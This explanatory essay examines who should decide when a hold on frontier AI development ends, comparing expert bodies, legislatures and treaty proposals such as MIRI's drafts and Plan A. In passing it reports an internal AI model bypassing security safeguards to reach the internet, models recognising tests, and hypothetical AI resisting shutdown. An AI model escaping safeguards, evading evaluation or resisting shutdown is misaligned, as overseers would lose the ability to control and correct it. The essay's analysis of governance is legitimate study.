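# Democratic legitimacy and technical expertise in deciding when to resume frontier AI development

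## What is being decided when a hold on frontier AI ends

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of that work. An AI system is aligned if its aims and behaviour are the ones its developers and society intend. Developers cannot yet guarantee alignment, and many of their staff warn that AI systems could soon become too capable for anyone to understand or control. One proposed remedy is a capability hold, a temporary, binding limit that keeps frontier AI at or below a set level of capability.

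The resumption decision is the decision to end or relax a temporary hold on frontier AI development. A sensible hold would come with exit criteria, the conditions that developers must meet before this happens. To meet them, developers would offer alignment evidence: test results, studies of a model's internals, incident records and arguments. They might organize it as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An expert body, which picks its members for technical knowledge and not by election or lot, could judge the evidence. So could a legislature, the voters, or a group of citizens drawn by lot. Whoever judges it needs legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind even those who disagree.

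How strong a claim each candidate has to make the resumption decision depends on what kind of question it is. The decision involves both questions of fact, which people routinely leave to specialists, and the question of how much danger they and their children should live with, which few would leave to a specialist.

### Why stop partway

A hold could be set at any capability level, including one far below today's systems. The case for a high level rests on what capable AI can contribute to alignment research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense at the time. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in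 ways researchers can learn from. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

A second reason is labour. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, expects large amounts of fast AI labour to speed up capability research by default. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith argues that disaster is likely if safety research cannot use this labour to a comparable degree, at least where the safety problems are hard and nobody restrains capabilities much. This explains the interest in a "sweet spot", where AI systems are able enough to transform safety research but still too weak to overpower the people using them. Plan A, a 2026 proposal for a long stop at about the level of top human experts, follows this logic. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence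 instead asks for a prohibition until scientists agree on safety and the public agrees to go ahead.

At the sweet spot, the assistants doing the alignment research would be systems whose own alignment is in doubt, and a subtly misaligned assistant could produce work that looks sound but isn't. The same assistants can also do capability research, which will undermine the hold unless it limits what people use AI for as well as how capable AI gets.

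### What exists at the end of 2026

No general hold is in force, only voluntary delays by individual companies. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. Anthropic wants the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

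Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician and long-standing critic of the AI race, had already compared Amodei's proposed slowdown to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing only from 90 to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the new speed from 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

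A company can end a self-imposed delay on its own judgment, but a hold across the whole industry would need mechanisms that do not exist. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

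### What resuming would mean

Resuming could mean several different things. The mildest version replaces the current limit with one that is a step higher. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed something like this in OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, which gives human control of the future as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses people. Their limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

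Any such limit needs a unit, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But the essay does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or attach a penalty, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Commenting on the essay in *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh on the principle but about right for the version OpenAI published, because a limit that can always rise constrains a developer only if someone else can refuse to raise it.

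A regulator could instead approve a single training run by one developer, under stated conditions, and keep everyone else under the old limit. Or it could remove the limit altogether. Removing the limit requires much stronger evidence than raising it by one step, because the regulator needs confidence about systems that nobody has built or tested, including whatever those systems go on to build. For a one-step increase, it needs confidence only about systems slightly beyond those already being studied.

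A decision-maker who approves small steps one at a time can end up accepting a total risk they would have refused outright. If each step carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe (an invented figure), ten steps would carry a combined chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. A rule for approving single steps therefore also needs a limit on the total risk.

### Facts and values in the decision

The decision has four parts, and they differ in how much of each evidence could settle.

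| Part of the decision | What evidence could settle | What evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe if development resumes now | How likely each outcome is | Which outcomes count as a catastrophe |
| Fall in that probability with more waiting | How fast safety research moves, and whether the hold would last | Very little |
| Cost of waiting | What people lose each year, and which people | How to weigh those losses against each other and against the risk |
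| Acceptable risk | What people say they would accept | How much risk anyone may impose on others |

The probability of catastrophe has no single value until somebody defines "catastrophe". Amodei worries about a swarm of AI agents that takes over much of the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Human extinction is a different event with a different probability. The probability also depends on how developers resume. Amodei objects to treating AI risk as if it had fixed odds, because the odds depend on how carefully people train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A legislature can therefore learn little about the risk of full release from an estimate for a closely watched training run.

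The most purely technical part of the decision is forecasting how much the risk would fall with more waiting, which is very hard. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress while researchers have only weaker systems to study, then speeds up sharply once they have the real one. He also assumes that this very rapid progress lasts weeks to months, followed by perhaps another year of fast progress, several slower years and a long tail in which little improves. If that is right, most of the benefit of a hold comes early. But the numbers are assumptions, and a badly run hold could raise the risk, for instance if a secret project continued while open and careful ones paused.

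If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it means that more people die. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects a well-aligned superintelligence to prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. How many people would die because of a year's delay is a factual question, though a speculative one. But people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and are the least likely to live to see a late one. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, moves Bostrom's best launch date earlier, and whether to give them that weight is a moral question that no experiment could settle.

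The last part is the acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a decision-maker would still allow development to resume. It must be above zero for development ever to resume because, as Amodei says, nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero. Opinions on where to set it span nearly the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. In his simplest model, Bostrom counts only people alive now and looks for the choice that maximizes their life expectancy. They have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom supposes that if all goes well with superintelligence, they would have 1,400, which is the life expectancy if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at a risk x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below about 97 percent.

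If success added only 20 years rather than 1,360, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would drop to 33 percent. That change depends on a disputed fact about medicine, but others depend only on values. Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and when Bostrom builds such caution into the models, the best launch date moves later. Counting future generations matters even more, and Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can then be right if they lower the risk of extinction. The calculation also gives the same score to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97 percent of people for the benefit of the rest, though hardly anybody would approve the second.

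Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. They seem unwilling to trade control for any benefit, however large, but their position leaves open what chance of losing control would count as giving it up. Constantin reports that OpenAI leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

### A worked example

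A little arithmetic shows how the parts interact. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if development resumes now, and *q* the probability if it resumes after *T* more years. Let *L* be the loss in a catastrophe and *c* the cost of each year of waiting, in the same units as *L*. Waiting lowers the expected loss by (*p* − *q*) × *L* and costs *c* × *T*. So resume when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* < *c* × *T*.

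In this illustration, *p* = 0.15, *q* = 0.10, *L* = 1 and *T* = 3. The benefit of waiting three years is then 0.05, which outweighs the harm of delay if *c* is below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. A person who sets *c* at 0.01, and so regards a year's delay as one hundredth as bad as the catastrophe, puts the total harm of delay at 0.03 and would wait. A person who sets *c* at 0.02 puts it at 0.06 and would resume. They agree on every technical estimate, so further alignment research would lead them to the same decision only if it changed *p* or *q*.

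One way to estimate *c* is from the death rate. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, future generations do not count, and AI would have prevented every one of those deaths from the first day. Then *c* is about 0.0075, and the example favours waiting, even though these assumptions are generous to the case for speed. To reach 0.02, a person has to add something, such as the better lives AI might bring to the living or the danger that a hostile state develops the technology first. Counting future generations makes *L* larger, which reduces *c* proportionally.

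Bostrom's models lean towards resuming, partly because of a simplification. They assume everyone has the same constant chance of dying, 1 in 40 a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years. Actual deaths cluster in old age, and the current rate is nearer 1 in 130 a year. Over a three-year delay, the difference is large enough to change the example's result from waiting at 1 in 130 to resuming at 1 in 40. Anyone who sees only the recommendation would miss this dispute about modelling, which is a good reason to involve people with technical training in the decision.

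The formula leaves out the acceptable-risk threshold. It compares only resuming now with resuming later, so it excludes the option of never resuming. If *p* is 0.5 and safety research has stalled, *q* is also 0.5. Waiting then gains nothing, and the formula favours resuming at once despite a 50% chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's models give similar results. Very slow safety progress mostly favours an earlier launch, although in extreme cases it is best never to launch. Anyone who thinks some risks are too high whatever the alternative has to add the threshold as a separate condition, which would keep the hold in place while research is stalled.

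The choice of *T* matters too. Suppose the risk falls from 0.15 to 0.125 in the first year and reaches 0.10 only after the third. For the person with *c* at 0.02, waiting the first year gains 0.025 and loses 0.02, while waiting the next two gains another 0.025 and loses 0.04. That person should wait one year and then resume, although the three-year comparison favoured resuming immediately. An expert body that offers only "now or in three years" has removed that option before anyone else can consider it.

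### Whether experts can keep to the facts

An argument from the philosophy of science challenges the division of labour suggested above, in which experts estimate *p* and *q* and somebody else settles the rest. No amount of evidence proves a scientific hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that the strength of evidence needed depends on "how serious a mistake would be". People demand more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science.

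Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they had not required a higher one, and whether anyone had even put the question in that form. An expert body that declared a new generation of AI "safe enough to resume" would face the same questions. It can err by approving a dangerous system or by holding back a safe one, and stricter standards of proof make the first error rarer but the second more common. When it announces that the evidence is sufficient, it has already decided how to trade one error against the other.

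The natural reply is that experts should only report a probability and leave the threshold to others. Rudner anticipated this objection, and Richard Jeffrey gave it its best-known form in 1956. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them. The same finding may inform many decisions with very different stakes, so no single standard of "enough" could suit them all.

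Rudner's answer was that reporting a probability of, say, 0.15 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.15, which also requires a value judgment. That is a little too quick, because a researcher can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a hypothesis about what that degree is. Katie Steele, a philosopher who defends Rudner's conclusion, concedes that critics were right to attack the argument. She tries to repair it in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* by looking at the form in which advisers have to deliver their results and at the difference between private and public decisions. A private belief may be vague and shifting, but an official report usually has to give a number or a word from a fixed scale. An adviser whose belief falls between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" has to choose which way to round, and choosing sensibly means asking which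 mistake would do more harm.

Heather Douglas found that values enter even earlier in the research. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* recounts how philosophers first tried to confine values to the choice of what to study, and how several writers of the 1950s and 1960s saw that values also entered when scientists weighed evidence. Douglas's 2000 paper on inductive risk used studies of dioxin and cancer in rats, in which pathologists reading the same liver slides disagreed about which showed tumours. Pathologists had to classify borderline slides one way or the other, and each choice made one kind of error more likely, before anyone had computed a probability. AI testing has borderline cases too. If a model behaves well in a test but shows signs of having recognized that it was a test, an evaluator can record a pass, record a failure or discard the result, and the probability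 reported to the public depends on hundreds of such judgments.

This matters more when the evidence is coarse, and evidence about AI may be very coarse. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the timing models, the simulated tests are better at separating "clearly terrible" from "not obviously terrible" than at telling a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In the worked example, the only benefit of waiting was that the risk fell from 15 to 10 percent. If real tests are no more precise, an honest expert body would report a broad range for the benefit of waiting, and its choice of a best guess within that range would largely determine the decision.

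The division of labour still holds in a weaker form. Jeffrey is right that experts should not set the threshold, and Rudner, Steele and Douglas do not give them special authority to set it. But an expert's estimate is not free of values, so others cannot simply compare it with a threshold of their own. Rudner wanted scientists to state precisely which value judgments they had made and which they might have made instead. An expert body on AI would do this by publishing ranges, saying how it treated ambiguous results, and showing how its estimate would have changed if it had treated them differently.

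### Why irreversibility matters

Regulators can correct most mistakes. An agency that approves a harmful drug can withdraw it, and one that sets a speed limit too high can count the crashes and lower it. People suffer in the meantime, but the regulator learns, and the public can remove the officials responsible. A catastrophe from frontier AI might allow none of this. A system that has escaped human control may resist being switched off, and copies of its weights may sit on machines that nobody can find. If the outcome is extinction or a lasting loss of control, it will be too late to apply the lesson. For the same reason, there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate *p*, so the estimate has to rest on argument, models and smaller incidents.

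Waiting too long is a different kind of mistake. A country that discovers it has held back a safe technology for two years can still release it, but it can't bring back the people the technology could have saved in that time. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, for whom refusing surgery is also a gamble. The analogy is partly fair, but the patient consents to the operation, and if it fails, other patients can still have it later. Waiting also preserves the option to resume only while the hold lasts, and the hold can end irreversibly without any decision by the people who run it if a rival state or a hidden project builds the dangerous system first.

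While it does, that option has a value that the simple formula leaves out. Suppose the risk now looks like 0.15, but the true figure is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, and one more year of research would reveal which. The year would not make the system safer, so the average risk would stay at 0.15 and the formula would favour resuming today. If the benefit of resuming is 0.20 on the same scale, resuming today is worth 0.20 − 0.15, or 0.05. A decision-maker who waits will resume if the risk turns out to be 0.05, for a net gain of 0.15, and will refuse if it turns out to be 0.25, for a gain of zero. Those gains average 0.075, so waiting is better than resuming today whenever the loss from a year's delay is less than 0.025.

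That advantage comes entirely from irreversibility. If a government could resume development, discover that the higher risk was the true one, and back out unharmed, it would have no reason to wait. The argument is therefore strongest against full release. It is weaker against a single training run on an isolated system, because the developer could delete the weights afterwards. Such a run may even be the best way to find out which of the two risks is the true one.

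It also counts against ending a hold on a date fixed in advance. Bostrom concludes that once tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, decision-makers should choose a policy of going ahead quickly after good results and continuing to wait after bad ones. A well-written exit criterion is a policy of this kind. Its value depends, as Bostrom also says, on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

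## Who would decide under the proposals of 2025 and 2026

People who draft plans to halt AI have put much more work into how to start a halt than how to end one. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for models in earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the treaty once its purpose was achieved. The exit clauses in these treaties mostly cover members that want to leave early. Several let a state withdraw when "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that way in 2002. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, any signatory could end the warship limits for everyone by giving two years' notice, and Japan eventually did.

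A capability hold should end because it has succeeded, so its drafters have to decide who declares success and what happens by default if the people in charge cannot agree. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ on that default at least as much as on whether experts or politicians should decide.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence gives the public a larger formal role than any of the detailed plans do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to steer technology away from extreme risks, issued it in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and a broad consensus among scientists that the work "will be done safely and controllably". They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve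 Bannon and Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

Under the Statement's wording, both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a government could accept that scientists and the public were ready and still keep the prohibition. More importantly, the Statement doesn't say who would certify either condition. "Scientific consensus" could mean agreement among alignment researchers, many of whom work for companies that want to build more capable systems, or among computer scientists in general, few of whom have tested a frontier model before release. These groups might well disagree. The words "will be done" also cover both the method and the conduct of whoever builds the system. Scientists could agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a company in a hurry would follow it, and their training gives them no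 special insight into whether it would.

"Public buy-in" is even vaguer, because it could mean a poll, an election or a referendum, in one country or in all of them. In a US poll that the Institute released with its call, 64 percent of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Taken literally, that answer makes their consent depend on scientists' agreement.

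The signatories' comments differ on who should decide. Bengio wants the public to have a much stronger say. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, describes the Statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, a description that leaves out the public. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official, would keep such a technology locked up until "developers and their funders", who have the most money at stake, know that it cannot escape human control. The Statement probably had to be vague to attract such a broad coalition, but as a result its members could all support the prohibition and then disagree about when to lift it.

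The campaign group PauseAI also treats safety and permission as separate questions. It would allow even safe, controllable superintelligence only under "strong democratic control", because it considers such a system too powerful for one company or country to control. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI would never allow anyone to train superintelligence.

### MIRI's treaty and its US–China agreement

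The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted two legal texts with very different voting rules. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second, a US–China agreement, was published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

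Both texts limit the computation used in training, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and put runs above 10²² under supervision. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴. MIRI's limit is therefore below the scale of near-frontier training at that time, and far below the level at which Plan A would stop. Returning to the frontier would probably take many separate increases in the limit.

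Under the treaty, a new International Superintelligence Agency would decide on these increases. Its expert staff, the Technical Secretariat, would propose new limits through a Director-General, and an Executive Council of 15 states would vote on them if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. A majority of the members present would be enough. The Executive Council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who would have no veto, and ten other states that the member states elect for two-year terms.

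The treaty sets a low bar for raising the limit. Ten states make a quorum, so six votes could raise it for the whole world, even if neither the United States nor China voted in favor. Letting a medical project exceed the limit while everybody else stayed under it would require a two-thirds majority. With all 15 Council members voting, that exception would need ten votes, two more than raising the limit for everyone. The drafters, who say they are not well versed in international law, may not have intended this, and a real negotiation would surely fix it.

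The Director-General could also change the limit alone, for up to 30 days, when "inaction poses a security risk". The obvious use is to tighten the rules after an alarming discovery, but the wording would also allow loosening them, for instance if a hidden project seemed close to overtaking everyone else. Scher and colleagues, whose agreement keeps this power, estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, 16,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ in a week, ten times the banned amount. A model trained during the 30 days would still exist if the Council restored the old limit on day 31.

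Ending the treaty's ban on superintelligence is much harder than raising the limit. The treaty has no end date, and any member state can block an amendment to its main text by voting against it. A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but withdrawal would not allow it to resume. It has to surrender its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable during the notice period, and the remaining members could still act against it afterwards, including militarily, if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. The Council could still get around the ban by majority vote if it kept raising the limit while insisting that no permitted system was yet superintelligent.

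MIRI's US–China agreement replaces the 15-member council with one that initially has two members. This Executive Council can make changes only by consensus, and each government can veto what the expert staff decide. Even a supervised training run below the banned level needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, whereas under the treaty such a run could go ahead if the agency failed to respond within 30 days. According to MIRI's *Summary*, amendments also need the Council's consensus, and a conference reviews the agreement every three years.

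Scher and colleagues chose this structure because the two countries lead in AI and no agreement could work without them. They also think an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve changes. The Council could invite other states to join its discussions or become members, but most governments would have no vote on when development resumes.

A consensus rule makes it hard to fix that by adding members. Suppose each state independently has an 80 percent chance of supporting an increase in the limit (an invented figure, and real governments would influence one another). Two states would both agree 64 percent of the time, five would all agree about 33 percent of the time, and 15 would all agree only about 3.5 percent of the time. If the same 15 states decided by simple majority, they would approve the increase more than 99 percent of the time.

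The treaty's only provision on the evidence required is that the agency may test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise those limits. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves, and there would have to be an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders might want further conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

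They do not turn this list into a test that a developer could pass or fail. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They leave the Council's members to decide how far that share would have to fall before there is a consensus. They call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, so the acceptable-risk threshold would have to be lower than that, but they do not propose a figure.

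Citizens would take part in either of MIRI's arrangements only through their governments. The details of the experts' test results would stay secret unless the Director-General thought publishing them might reduce the chance of human extinction. Voters would therefore have to rely mostly on their government's own account to judge whether it was right to raise the limit.

### Whether the exit can wait

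Some people who favour a slower, supervised build-up of AI over a long halt object that MIRI's proposal has no exit plan. One defender replied that the governing body MIRI proposes could change the rules once developers produced credible safety cases. Anything more specific would be guesswork today, the defender argued, and should be left to people who will know more later. The critics answered that a body that approves development based on safety cases would be close to Plan A. Their more basic objection was that MIRI's restrictions would slow the research that might produce good safety cases.

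Nobody in 2026 can specify the tests that an AI system should pass in 2040, and a treaty that tried would probably lock in the wrong ones. But deciding whether to resume also requires setting a threshold for acceptable risk, and better alignment research will not show how much risk people ought to accept. Nor does the need for better evidence explain why two governments, or 15, should be the ones to weigh it. At the start, when no state yet knows whether it will be the one that wants to resume, negotiators could agree on the threshold and on who decides.

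Finke has worked out the most detailed scheme for setting the conditions later. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training computation, and it treats relaxing the limit and ending the agreement as separate steps, with a series of gradual increases between them. During the agreement's five-year term, the signatories would set up an organization to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. The signatories would then decide whether to accept them, although in one variation a designated group of signatories would decide for everyone.

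Finke also considered giving the decision to a council of AI safety experts, who might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years if development went ahead without limits. But a government could accept the experts' competence and still reject their answer. It might worry more than they do about mass unemployment, or be more or less cautious about the same risk. Governments that foresaw this would be less willing to sign.

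A narrower task for the experts would be to judge whether researchers had solved problems from an agreed list, as mathematicians do with the Millennium Prize Problems. Politicians would then choose the problems. The results would still be hard to interpret, as one of Finke's examples illustrates. A developer paid testers to make an AI system produce harmful output, and in 3,000 hours of work none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. The system would have met an exit criterion that specified only the closed test and counted that result as a pass.

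The organization in Finke's final proposal would write the conditions and judge whether developers had met them, but governments would have to approve the conditions first. If governments could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

This reverses the default in MIRI's US–China agreement, where a government can keep the hold by refusing to lift it. In Finke's scheme, a government that wants to resume can reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to expire, even if nobody has shown that resuming is safe. Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date would give developers time to prepare for a burst of work and give lobbyists a date to target. The expiry does make the agreement less frightening to sign, and Finke ranks national sovereignty second only to how accurately a condition tracks the real risk. Still,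 letting the hold lapse without evidence of safety seems a serious drawback. Keeping the old limit until the parties agreed on something better would preserve the hold, and a state that could not accept this could use Finke's separate withdrawal clause, which requires extraordinary events and only four months' notice.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released Plan A on 9 July, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Six people wrote it, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Plan A is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, AI keeps improving for some years before the long stop.

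The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the text, explains the arrangement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments audit each other's data centres and set a common ceiling on AI capability, which they raise together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for a share of the benefits and become what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers. While the ceiling remains at that level, very large numbers of AI systems work on alignment inside secure data centres.

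So far this resembles the two-member council in MIRI's agreement, but Plan A has no council procedure. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, quotes a passage set in 2031 in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while in use. This would be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine safety cases based on studying a model before release, because the model could gain new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators and independent risk assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. Over time, every country bans the practices that most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout".

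The critic objects that states already behave this way without an agreement. States usually sign agreements to replace some of their arguing with rules, as members of the World Trade Organization did when they set up a system for settling disputes. The lack of a tie-breaking rule matters more under Plan A because each government could destroy the other's AI computing capacity, though it would lose its own. A leader about to sign would want to know what would happen before a disagreement reached that point. The critic doubts that the omission is accidental, since any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

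One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and thought even this loose arrangement was better than none. The last claim is plausible, because two governments that can see each other's research will bargain better than two that are guessing. Mutual inspection may also persuade both to stop, but it does not give them a way to decide whether they may resume. If they did resume, nobody outside the two governments could tell whether they had good reasons or one had outbluffed the other.

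Under the plan, unlike any of the treaties, humans would decide to trust AI systems, and the more dangerous decision to resume would then rest largely on those systems' judgment. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, they give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. The step to superintelligence comes after this handover. Alexander writes that if the AI systems then wanted until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time. If people had been wrong about the systems' alignment, no human body would have an independent chance to catch the error.

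Plan A offers the public information. Companies would have to publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques used in frontier research, though customers' conversations could stay private. In the story, companies and nonprofits all over the world argue publicly about the Chinese discovery. When a reader of the announcement proposed banning the publication of AI research, a member of the team answered that this would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases. Plan A's openness is an advantage over MIRI's confidential tests, but it gives citizens no vote or veto. The reader who proposed the ban was unimpressed by a plan in which outsiders watch the laboratories and apply pressure when they dislike what they see.

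Alexander adds that the authors expect AI forecasting tools to help voters and politicians judge which policies will go well. These tools could help a great deal with policy on taxes or medicine. Using them to decide whether to trust AI is more awkward, because their forecasts would then be about themselves or systems much like them.

### Who decides now

Nobody has adopted any of these plans. The closest thing to a resumption decision so far came from the US Commerce Department, which used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. A Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), gives the background. A presidential order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30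 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in practice the result looks a lot like licensing.

This restriction applied to two finished products, not to frontier development as a whole, but it shows how fast an executive body can act. The stop was imposed and lifted within 19 days, whereas MIRI's treaty would give its agency 30 days to answer a routine application. However, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding the details of the framework in early November. If a future hold ended in the same way, the public would learn of the decision without being able to check the reasons.

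Congress could write the exit conditions into law instead. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a bill for a pause. A later Congress could change or repeal the conditions in such a law by passing another, so elected politicians would keep final authority over any expert body the law created. They could use that authority to end a pause early as easily as to enforce its terms. A national law would also leave developers in other countries free to continue.

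Otherwise the companies decide for themselves. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode counts in favour of company judgment, since OpenAI gave up a launch it presumably wanted. But OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and stood to lose from a failure. A company under more financial pressure could lower the standard, and outsiders would have no formal way to object.

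Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier has a similar limit where it depends on Anthropic alone. Amodei promises to stop if nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic would make that judgment itself. This leaves open who could make the company stop if it believed AI could be built safely, or who could refuse it permission to restart. A fixed wait, such as the company's 14 days, also ends whether or not anyone has learned enough by then.

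In a July 2026 statement, employees of AI companies ask for tools to pace AI development across firms. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement's message, according to Choussat and Khoja (2026) in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. The employees do not specify who would use the tools, how slow the pace should be or what would justify speeding up again. Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, think much of the technical obstacle to a slowdown is already gone, because the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies without waiting for futuristic technology. If they are right, governments could start a verified slowdown quite soon, and would then have to negotiate the terms for ending it while it was under way.

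### The proposals compared

The last column gives the outcome when the people or governments in charge cannot agree to relax the hold.

| Proposal | Who may relax or end the hold | Vote | Evidence | Where the public enters | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody named | None specified | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control | Strong public buy-in is a condition | The prohibition stays |
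| MIRI's treaty | A 15-state council for the training limits; all member states for the ban itself | Majority for the limits; no votes against for the ban | The agency's tests of permitted models | Through governments | The limits stay |
| MIRI's US–China agreement | The United States and China, plus any states they admit to the council | Consensus | Suggested conditions, including a long record of success in alignment research | Through the governments on the council | The limits stay |
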